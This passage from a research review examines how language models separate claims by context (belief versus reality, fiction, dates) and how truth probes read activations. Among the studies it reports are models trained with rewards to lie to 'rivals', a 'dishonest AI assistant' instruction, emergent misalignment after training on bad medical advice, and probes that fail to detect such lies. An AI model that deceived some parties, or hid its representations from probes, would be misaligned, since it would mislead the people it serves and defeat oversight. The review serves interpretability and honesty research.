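In ordinary use, too, models differ most in drawing inferences. Several large commercial models made no errors when Steele and colleagues gave them prompts with up to eight objects, each with a real and a painted colour. When the models had to work out the painted colours from a rule, the strongest still scored between 90 and 100 per cent, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31 per cent. A model may therefore keep stated claims in the right contexts but still fail to draw the right conclusions within them.

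### Belief and reality

A companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examines one pair of contexts, what a character believes and what is true. In its prompts, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The experiments use models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families, because smaller ones could not reliably work out a character's belief from what the character had seen.

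A subspace learned at the colour word from questions about Anna's belief had 87 to 95 per cent as much effect on questions about reality as on questions about her belief. The subspace therefore stores "blue" or "red" in much the same way whichever context the colour belongs to. From the activations at the same word, a classifier could still distinguish perfectly between colours in the clause about belief and colours in the clause about reality, but the subspace doesn't use that information to choose between contexts.

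The model chooses between contexts at the end of the question. To show this, Steele and colleagues swapped in activations from a donor prompt about a different object with a different colour. The model always switched to the colour that its own prompt gave for the other context, whereas it would have output the donor's colour if the swap had carried a colour. This control also matters for the transfer index, which counted a swap as successful when the model output the donor's colour. A subspace could produce that result by carrying the colour itself. Similar controls for paintings and nested contexts also point to routing, but the paper does not report one for every pair of contexts in the transfer tests.

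Belief and reality had separate routers. Each router had at most 28 per cent of its usual effect when applied to the other's task, just under the limit of 30 per cent set before the tests on the second and third model families. This seems to conflict with a single router for many contexts. Steele and colleagues reply that the contexts that share a router are those that have to be stated in the text, such as beliefs and paintings, while reality is the default. When the prompt ended with just "The cup is", models gave the real colour 75 to 100 per cent of the time. But present and past belief also have to be stated in the text, and they had separate routers in the nested prompts, so it is unclear how widely contexts share a router.

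The companion paper also has the best evidence that the model relies on the router's directions in ordinary runs, and not only when researchers swap something in. The test was to remove those directions from ordinary runs without swapping anything in. In OLMo-2, this cut accuracy on questions about belief from 96 per cent to zero, and on questions about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing random directions, or the router for the other context, made almost no difference.

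### Lookbacks

An earlier account of how models track beliefs does not include a separate marker for contexts. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models stories in which, for instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown", as its instructions specify, when asked what Bob believes it contains.

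Prakash and colleagues traced the process most fully in Llama-3-70B:

1. As the model reads, it marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they serve as an address.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies the same marks to the last word of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the text, matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the mark "second drink".
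4. It then uses that mark to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

The most convincing evidence comes from copying activations from one story into another. The second story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea". When the researchers copied its activations at the last word into the first story after layer 56, the first story's answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense if those layers hold only "first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first.

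If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates a further mark for that sentence and uses it to bring Carla's action into its answer about Bob. The sentence works like a lifting rule in Cyc, since a claim passes from Carla's knowledge to Bob's only if the story includes it. This is much closer to controlled transfer than what happens between the partitions that training produces, where claims pass between contexts that merely resemble each other. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what information the model moves when it uses this mark, because two characters were too few to distinguish the possibilities.

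In their account, Carla is part of the address. That works for beliefs but not for the colour of a cup in a painting, which has no believer to look up. Steele's router applies to both. The companion paper tries to combine the two accounts. If the prompt states a belief, the value goes straight into the slot. If the model has to infer the belief from what a character saw, a lookback first works out the value and then puts it in the same slot. In support, changing which event a character saw altered at least 98 to 99 per cent of the inferred beliefs, while adding a remark about what the character saw left at least 95 per cent of the stated ones unchanged. The router may be the pointer in a lookback, but nobody has yet tested this at the level of attention.

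### When the prompt contains only the name of the context

These experiments use short, formulaic sentences and mostly simple attributes such as colours and drinks. Steele's core results come from models of about three billion parameters. A more basic limit is that the prompt supplies every value. The model can look back at "the cup is green", and a user can edit one sentence to change what is true in the painting without changing what is true in reality. If the weights store two conflicting laws of gravity, the model has no sentence to look back at, and editing the prompt won't change either law. Steele and colleagues did not test conflicting claims stored in the weights.

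The nearest evidence concerns facts that change over time. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a few attention heads that seem to specialise in dates. Switching off two of them in Llama-2 lowered the average probability of the right answer for a given year from 29.7 to 25.6 per cent, but hardly affected answers about facts that don't change. Without these heads, the model more often gave an answer that was right for another year. The effect was small, so most of the selection by date must happen elsewhere in the model.

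Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a year in the prompt affects the answers of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should be completed with Real Madrid, and the same words with 2020 should be completed with Juventus. The model must have both facts in its weights, since the prompt contains neither. The year changes how the model represents Ronaldo as it reads his name, and the model also uses the year directly when it processes the last word of the prompt. Most answers depended on both routes, and their effects roughly added up. When the researchers moved the representation of a name from a prompt with one year to a prompt with another, the first year's answer became more likely and the second year's less likely, while the likelihood of answers for other years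 hardly changed.

This is context selection among stored facts, but it may work differently from Steele's router. Niwa and colleagues averaged the changes that a different year made to the representations of other people and organisations, then applied that average to the one in question. The average change had at most about a quarter of the effect of the true representation, which suggests that the year selects facts largely separately for each subject. However, hand-built directions of this kind also failed in Steele's experiments, where a learned subspace succeeded. A selector for years that is shared across subjects therefore remains possible until someone tries a learned subspace on stored facts. Niwa and colleagues also included only questions that the models answered correctly, so their study does not measure how often models answer with a fact from the wrong year.

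A mechanism that selects among dated facts is harder to build on purpose. *Engram Injection* (2026) added dated facts to a model's parameters, and the model could recall them without seeing them in the prompt. But a single mechanism failed to find both the right fact and the version valid at a given time.

Stored knowledge also shows something like the split between statements and inferences. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year a model treats as the present by asking it directly and by checking its choice of tense after phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is past. Then they put a different current year in the prompt. A one-billion-parameter model trained to use such prompts stated the new year correctly for 94.6 per cent of 351 target years, but its tenses matched the new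 year for only 1.7 per cent. The best of the larger models they tried reached 53 per cent on tenses. Editing the weights could change the year that the tenses implied, but the stated year then stayed almost the same. A model told to answer as if it were 1995 may therefore state that year correctly but still choose tenses that fit a much later one.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar gap in models playing historical figures. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on answers in character, said it was the character in 98 per cent of its replies but reasoned from the character's outdated beliefs in only 34.5 per cent of follow-up questions. More intensive training in the character's outlook raised the second figure to 70 per cent.

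Fiction is the least explored case. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a dataset that includes fictional truths such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", but no real-world fact contradicts that statement. The gravity novel would be a harder test. Researchers would train a model on both the real law and the novel's law, then give it prompts that name the world but not its law. They would learn a subspace that switches between the two laws and check whether the switch changes the law the model states, the orbit it calculates, or both.

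## Reading truth relative to a context from a model's activations

Researchers could also study a model trained on both laws of gravity without first finding the mechanism that chooses between them. They could give it a claim, such as "doubling the distance cuts the pull to an eighth", and look in its activations for a sign that it treats the claim as true. If the model keeps contexts apart, the sign should appear when the prompt is about the novel but not when it is about the real world. The usual tool is a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations.

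### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a standard recipe. They take statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", run each one through a model, and record the activations at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B this gives a list *h* of 4,096 numbers. With μ as the average list over all the training statements, the probe calculates

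p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The dot product multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Training changes the probe's weights *w* but not the model. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the probe's score. Some use a simpler version, in which *w* is the average of the activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

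The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

A probe can do very well on the kind of statement it was trained on and still not measure truth. Probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on sentences like the one about Paris were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They had apparently learned something like whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only when the sentence has no "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Probes could detect the truth of arithmetic statements only in later layers,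 and they transferred less well to statements that took several steps to check.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why training might produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model can predict text better if it represents which kind it is processing. A one-layer network trained on artificial text with this pattern first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false. For the same reason, training could instead produce a direction for whatever holds in the current document, rather than in the real world, since a sentence from the gravity novel makes further sentences from the novel more likely.

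### What a high score could mean

"Paris is in France" is true in reality, and it is what people expect an assistant to say. It is also true in the context of the prompt, since a prompt that names no context is normally about reality. If these three properties coincide in every training example, the probe may have learned any of them or a mixture.

Truth in reality, truth in the context and the expected answer differ in the gravity example. In a prompt about the novel, "doubling the distance cuts the pull to an eighth" is false in reality but true in the context. If the user has also asked for wrong answers only, the expected answer to "Is this so in the novel?" is no. A probe for truth in the context could test containment directly, and a probe for truth in reality could show whether the model still represents the real law as true while it discusses the novel. A probe for the expected answer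 would mostly predict the model's output, which researchers can see by letting it answer.

The expected answer can be read from activations. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements either truthfully or, as a "dishonest AI assistant", incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97 per cent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the first instruction and 10 per cent under the second. Probes predicted its output well in both cases. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the model preserves the facts and changes only its choice of word at a late stage. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and when a model nearly always answers wrongly, its output is nearly always the reverse of the truth. Each probe could therefore have predicted the output by reading either the truth or the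 answer the model was about to give.

### Relevant and irrelevant premises

An early study of how the prompt affects truth probes is Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Their prompts put a premise before a hypothesis. One premise describes a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. They defined the premise effect as

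PE = p(hypothesis, after the premise) − p(hypothesis, alone),

where p is the probe's output. It should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if the premise contradicts it.

The probes' outputs usually depended on context. For school science questions on Llama2-7b, one probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared alone, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. This probe was trained only on isolated statements, yet the direction it learned still responded to what the prompt asserted.

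Unfortunately, irrelevant text moved the probe about as much as relevant text did. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with an unrelated one, or with random characters, and expressed the resulting change as a multiple of PE. A perfect probe would score 0, but this one scored 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters. Training a probe on prompts with premises reduced these scores to 0.58 and 0.52, which are still large errors.

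In the picture prompts, a probe trained with premises gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.90 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.81 when it called the premise incorrect. The second figure should have been close to the 0.51 for hypotheses alone, because if nobody is playing in water, there is little reason to think the children are wet. The probe seems to have responded largely to the subject of the premise and only slightly to whether the prompt endorsed it. Reading truth relative to a context requires distinguishing the two, because a prompt can mention the novel's law in order to reject it.

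To test causation, Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama2-13b's activations for a premise along the truth direction, towards "false", and measured the score of the hypothesis that followed. The score fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premise supported, and rose for those it contradicted. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it relates one sentence to the next.

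Text in the prompt can also change the direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters support or refute the same statement, with and without an accompanying passage. For each statement they subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. The angle between the difference with the passage and the difference without it was

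θ = arccos( (*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (|*v*₁| |*v*₂|) ).

In early layers θ was near 90 degrees, so the two had almost nothing in common. It fell sharply in the middle layers, though never to zero, then levelled off or rose again in later layers. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned the difference 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did.

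A probe trained without a passage may therefore be least reliable when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, as a prompt about the novel would. However, the true and false responses to any one statement also differ in whether the model was told to support or refute it, so part of the angle may reflect how the passage changes the way the model handles that instruction.

### A conversation that reverses a probe

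The most striking changes come from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and supplied each answer in turn. A probe read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's raw score for answer *a* to question *q*, with *a*⁺ the factual answer and *a*⁻ the other one, then

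margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)],

summed over all the questions. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative total means that the probe now ranks the wrong answers above the right ones.

Lampinen and colleagues began with an "opposite day" prompt, which told Gemma to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer and included two examples. The probe's accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent, and the margin became negative. The facts had not changed, so the probe had probably learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. They then trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, always labelling the answers by the facts, so that it could no longer succeed by following the answer the game required.

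They applied it to two conversations that they replayed to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for general questions, and Gemma still answered 95 per cent of them correctly after either conversation. The margin became negative for questions on the conversation's subject, and accuracy on the questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero. A conversation that Gemma itself produced, with nearly the same user messages about consciousness, had a similar effect.

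This looks like a context boundary. The claims that belong to the conversation change while the rest of the model's knowledge stays the same, much as a microtheory can override a few inherited defaults and keep the others. Because the change is limited to those claims, a general disturbance from a long prompt is an unlikely explanation.

The result may still reflect only role-following. In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations adjust to the role of the moment and that the model's knowledge or beliefs have not fundamentally changed. Training the probe on opposite day also doesn't rule out that it tracks some form of expected answer. That game reverses all answers, whereas the chakra role calls for strange answers on one subject and ordinary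 ones on everything else, and the probe's training examples did not include that combination.

A role's opinions can form a context, so the two explanations overlap. But if the role works as a context, the model should also reason from the role's claims, and changing one claim should change the conclusions that depend on it. A model that is only following a role might change its yes-or-no answer and nothing else. The margin can't distinguish these cases, because the probe reads activations after the answer has appeared.

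Stories had much less effect. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions on that subject hardly moved. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name as the one under test becomes conscious. Someone who asks about the Sun after reading a story normally means the real Sun, so the margin should stay stable, and its stability suggests that the model did not take the fiction as fact. This result does not show whether the model represents what is true *in* the story. Testing that would require asking the same question about the story's Sun and checking whether the margin reverses.

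The effect of interventions depended just as much on the conversation. Adding a direction that normally pushed Gemma towards "yes" pushed it towards "no" on the chakra questions after the chakra conversation, but the consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal. The study used few conversations. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed the effect, but the 4-billion version showed little change.

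### Fictional facts and dishonest speakers

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* counts fictional truth as one of five kinds, along with definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and ethical truth. For every kind except ethical, it gave Llama-3.3-70B a request to "tell me a fact", followed by a true or false claim as the model's reply. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds transferred well to the others.

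A probe trained on facts about the real world will thus usually score "Peter Pan can fly" above "Peter Pan cannot fly". The probe may be detecting truth in whatever context the sentence suggests, or it may be detecting familiarity, since people write that Peter Pan can fly far more often than they deny it. The gravity novel could separate these explanations, because its law is less familiar than the real one.

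Researchers don't agree on how to label such sentences. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) counts statements about fictional entities as neither true nor false in the real world. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a probe with "neither" as a third label. This label is more useful for questions that a context leaves open, such as the maiden name of Sherlock Holmes's mother in the stories.

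The probes failed on two datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its own answer for one that a self-described expert preferred. In the other, the prompt asked the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The researchers labelled true statements as lies in this second dataset, because the user had asked for falsehoods. With those labels, a probe that tracked plain truth would score near 0, and one that tracked whether a statement was what the user had asked for would score near 1. A score of about 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently.

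One probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, which the paper describes as evidence of a general truth direction. But the probe's labels reverse when the prompt asks for a dishonest speaker, so it detects something closer to honesty, as the researchers define it for each situation, than to literal truth alone.

The geometry of the probes explains much of this. An ordinary cosine measures whether two probes *a* and *b* point the same way, but most of the model's 8,192 dimensions hardly vary and contribute only noise. The paper instead uses

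cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) · √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so directions count in proportion to how much the activations vary along them. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. It gives researchers a way to check whether probes for two contexts have learned the same thing even if their weights look unrelated.

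A direction could be used to read truth from the model's activations without being useful for controlling its answers. In Llama-8B, pushing activations along most of the dataset-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced it.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues used pairs of claims to separate truth in reality from truth for a character. They matched false claims that Charles Darwin would have accepted, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. When the model plays Darwin, a probe for real truth should treat both kinds alike, while a probe for truth in Darwin's context should raise its scores only for the first kind.

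When a prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to play one of 15 characters, the claims that character would have accepted shifted slightly toward true in the model's activations, relative to the other claims. This happened for every character, but not with control prompts that contained neutral facts. The accepted claims still did not register as true. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised their score by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

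More intensive training in a character's outlook raised them by about 0.12. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it misbehave much more widely. Here, training on bad medical advice led to a 0.28 rise for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators.

The researchers also challenged each false claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The 70-billion-parameter model defended the claim 14 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on answers in character, 62 per cent after the intensive character training and 56 per cent after the misalignment training. The last two kinds of training led to similar behaviour but very different probe scores. Across individual claims, the correlation between the probe's score and whether the model defended the claim was only 0.21. A small shift in a probe's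 score is therefore weak evidence that a model won't act on a claim. This also matters when researchers use probes to check implanted beliefs, as in *Believe It or Not* (2025).

### When truth and the expected answer always agree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe can fail to distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. The prompt in his game contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival its opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies comes out the same whether the researcher means to measure the true bit or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

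With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so for that one probe

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC with rivals of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. These scores would sum to 1 for any model, because the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the true one. Another probe, trained on both allies and rivals with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

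The mixed probe can't have succeeded by combining the prescribed answer with the listener's identity. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and identity can reproduce that pattern. Jayabahu also changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 on every trial, so the probe couldn't read off the letter the model was about to produce.

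Mixed training used about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement, and it requires labelled examples of lies. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The bit then became readable only around layer 24 instead of layer 4, which counts against simple copying. A probe trained on two wordings of this task scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on two others. In this version, though, the model lied to rivals only some of the time.

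Training a probe only on allies doesn't always reverse it. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.82 and 0.97 for truth. We can tell from the labels that a probe is ambiguous, but not which property it has learned.

Retraining a probe for each condition adds another source of error. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, using the same Llama model. Probes retrained for each version scored from 0.08 to 1.00, as if some wordings had reversed how the model represented truth, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on all of them. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes whenever they changed the model's weights, but also checked their main results with the original probe. The rise in falsehoods after misalignment training was at least as large with the original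 probe. After intensive character training, the original probe also showed the rise in the character's false beliefs, but not an apparent fall in modern truths that the character would have rejected.

### Why role-play reverses some probes and not others

Lampinen and colleagues found that a role could reverse a probe's output, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play hardly changed it. This may be partly because they read activations at different positions. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the word "Yes" or "No", where they probably encode whether the current speaker would give that answer. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement that the user had presented. But their results changed little when they put the statement in the model's own turn, so position is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

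The studies also framed the claims differently. A prompt that names Darwin lets the model attribute the aether to him, and a story lets it attribute a civilisation inside the Sun to the fiction. In the conversations about chakras and consciousness, the model speaks as itself. Perhaps models keep claims separate from what they represent as true when the prompt marks those claims as belonging to another context, and otherwise revise what they represent as true. If so, the reversal in the chakra conversation was a failure to keep the role's claims separate, even though it didn't affect other subjects. Opposite day seems to be an exception because the pretence was explicit, but the probe that reversed had been trained only on ordinary prompts and may have been detecting the expected answer. The two studies used different models and subjects, so testing this explanation requires presenting the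 same claims with and without an explicit frame.

The framing would also help to explain the results with premises. Schouten and colleagues presented their premises as correct or incorrect, not as true in some other world, so it made sense for a model to use them when judging the next sentence. The effect of unrelated premises is harder to explain this way, and any probe for contexts has to be less sensitive to them.

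### A probe for truth in a context

A better design would return to the model trained on both laws, with prompts that name only the world. It needs four kinds of claim:

| Claim | True in reality | True in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the distance cuts gravity's pull to a quarter | yes | no |
| Doubling the distance cuts gravity's pull to an eighth | no | yes |
| A dropped cup falls | yes | yes |
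| A dropped cup rises | no | no |

Researchers would present every claim twice, once as a claim about the real world and once as a claim about the novel. With equal numbers of claims that are true in both, true only in reality, true only in the novel, and false in both, a probe that reads only truth in reality will do no better than chance on truth in the novel. To separate truth from the expected answer, researchers would ask the model for correct judgements in half of the prompts and incorrect ones in the other half, and would change the letters that stand for "true" and "false" from trial to trial. They would always train the probe to predict whether the claim is true in the context named in the prompt.

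The first two claims swap labels when the context changes. As in Jayabahu's game, no weighted sum of "true in reality" and "this is about the novel" can reproduce that swap, so a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the claim with its context. Researchers should train probes at every layer, because the model may not have combined the two in the early layers.

As with questions put to the model directly, some claims should follow from the novel without being stated in it, such as the pull at three times the distance. Each needs a real-world counterpart of equal difficulty, because Poulis and colleagues' probes did worse on claims with several steps. Other prompts should mention the novel only in passing, perhaps as a book the user's sister is reading, and then present a claim about a real planet. If mentioning the novel changes the probe's score, the probe has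 the same fault as those that responded to unrelated premises.

A probe trained on one novel might learn little more than that "an eighth" goes with a particular title. It should therefore be trained on many contexts, including different novels, years and people's opinions, and tested on new ones without retraining. If it fails on the new contexts but separate probes trained on each of them succeed, the model has the information but not in the common form that Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement calls for.

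Even a perfect score would not show that the model uses what the probe reads. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, the mixed probe never made a mistake, yet pushing activations along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The last step is therefore to intervene before the model answers. In a prompt about the novel, researchers would shift the activations for "doubling the distance cuts the pull to an eighth" towards "false", then repeat the test with shifts of equal size in random directions. Half of the questions should have "yes" as the right answer, so that a general push towards "no" isn't mistaken for disbelief. If the direction carries truth in the novel, the model should also change its calculation for three times the distance, while its answers about real planets should stay the same. If only the yes or no changes, the probe has probably found the expected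 answer.

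## Testing consistency within a context and leakage between contexts

Researchers can also test for contexts from a model's behavior alone, which is the only option for commercial models whose activations are not public. To test local consistency, they have to check whether the model's answers to related questions about one context could all be true together, because comparing the answers in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose a model's answers about the gravity novel are that the pull depends on one fixed power of the distance, that doubling the distance cuts the pull to an eighth, and that tripling it cuts the pull to a ninth. Any two of these claims could be true together, but all three can't, because with a fixed power the eighth implies an inverse-cube law and the ninth implies an inverse-square law.

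Repeating a single question doesn't test this either, because even an answer that never changes may be unconnected to anything else the model says.

### Facts and their neighbours

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, started with 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. Before each question, they inserted a conversation in which several other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 when it answered alone, but switched to Jacob Palis when its supposed peers chose him.

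Their explanation is that a model can hold a fact in isolation or as part of a connected body of knowledge, and that connected facts should be harder to dislodge. To measure this, they had another model write neighbouring questions for each of 2,000 facts. Some were yes-or-no questions about the person or thing named in the correct answer, such as a person's profession. Others asked about something that must be true if the answer is right, or offered a choice between the answer and similar alternatives. Each question had to make sense on its own, and a model that hadn't seen the expected answer had to reach it. A web search also had to support the answer, and at least two of three human experts had to approve the question. This left about eight neighbouring questions per fact.

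The consistency score is

score = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *p*₀ is the share of samples in which the model answers the original question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same shares for its *m* neighbours. If the model always gets the original question right and gets three neighbours right in 100, 90 and 40 per cent of samples, the score is 0.71. One neighbour that it always gets wrong reduces the score to zero.

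Xu, Zhao and colleagues took facts that a model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35 per cent that scored as best connected with the 35 per cent that scored as least connected. In three models, a small amount of interference from peers lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 per cent on the well-connected facts and by 26 to 29 per cent on the weakly connected ones. In a fourth model, which reasons before it answers, accuracy fell by 11 per cent on the well-connected facts and 23 per cent on the others. Asking a model to reconsider its answer nearly always reduced the loss, while asking it to reason step by step sometimes increased it.

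In some prompts the peers made only true remarks, such as facts about Leibniz when the right answer was Newton. Weakly connected answers still became much less accurate as these remarks accumulated, while well-connected ones stayed fairly stable. A check for contradictions in the prompt would have missed this problem, since the facts about Leibniz don't contradict the ones about Newton.

The score is a limited measure of local consistency because it compares each answer with the facts, not with the model's other answers. A model with a mistaken but coherent picture of Viana's career would score badly. To use the score for a novel, researchers would have to mark each answer by what is true in the novel, and they would still have to check separately whether the answers are consistent with each other.

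Xu, Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on 100 new facts so that its answers stayed the same whatever text came before the question. When that text was interfering, the model answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33 per cent for the best ordinary method. This consistency is useful when the question is about reality and the surrounding text is misleading. But a model that ignored all surrounding text would also ignore a prompt that asks about the novel.

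### A secret choice that drifts

A model's replies can be consistent even though no single context lies behind them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a version of twenty questions. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each reply, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, and then continued the original game without that question. They calculated

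drift rate = (number of times the reported choice changed) / (number of turns).

GPT-4o had a drift rate of 43 per cent with numbers and 23 per cent with named things, yet a judge model found no contradictions in its replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a different number after every turn, also without contradicting itself. The choice changed at least once in nearly all games. A model can change its choice without contradiction whenever its replies so far fit more than one item. For example, it can switch from a polar bear to a panda if no question has yet distinguished them.

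The model may never have made a choice. Nothing in the conversation records one, so each time the researchers ask, the model may just name an item that fits its earlier replies. Models kept to their choice when the prompt stated it. These models are now old, but the distinction between compatible replies and a stable choice still matters. In one fine-tuning experiment, penalising changes in the reported choice cut a model's drift rate from 37 to 14 per cent, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. After ordinary fine-tuning on games without contradictions, contradictions appeared in only 14 per cent of games, but the drift rate was still 32 per cent.

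In the gravity example, "cups fall" and "planets attract each other" therefore can't show which world a model is using, because both are true in both worlds. A test needs questions whose answers differ between the worlds. It should also put each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the model can't keep its answers consistent just by reading the previous ones.

### Conversations that change a model's answers

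In their tests with peers, Xu, Zhao and colleagues deliberately inserted wrong or distracting text. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of longer activities, some of which were not meant to persuade, in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, had it debate another model or read a long text, and then asked again.

They measured the change in three ways. For *stated belief*, the model chose between a statement and its opposite, and the shift is the percentage of cases where its choice changed. For *degree of agreement*, the model gave a number from 0 to 100, and movement away from its initial side counted as positive, so a fall from 80 to 50 is a shift of 30 points. For *behaviour*, the model had to complete a task with software tools, and another model judged which position its choices implied. For instance, booking a vegan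 restaurant might imply support for veganism.

| Model | Activity | Stated belief changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

The debates lasted ten rounds and covered moral dilemmas and requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. The reading texts were political works of up to 80,000 words, and the questions covered issues such as gun control. Stated beliefs and behaviour both changed, but not always to the same extent. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

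Both models in the debates were discussing what is right in the real world, so there was only one context, and the 54.7 per cent for GPT-5 isn't evidence of leakage between contexts. A model that changes its answer after hearing an argument may have been convinced or may have given in, and moral dilemmas have no agreed answers that would distinguish the two.

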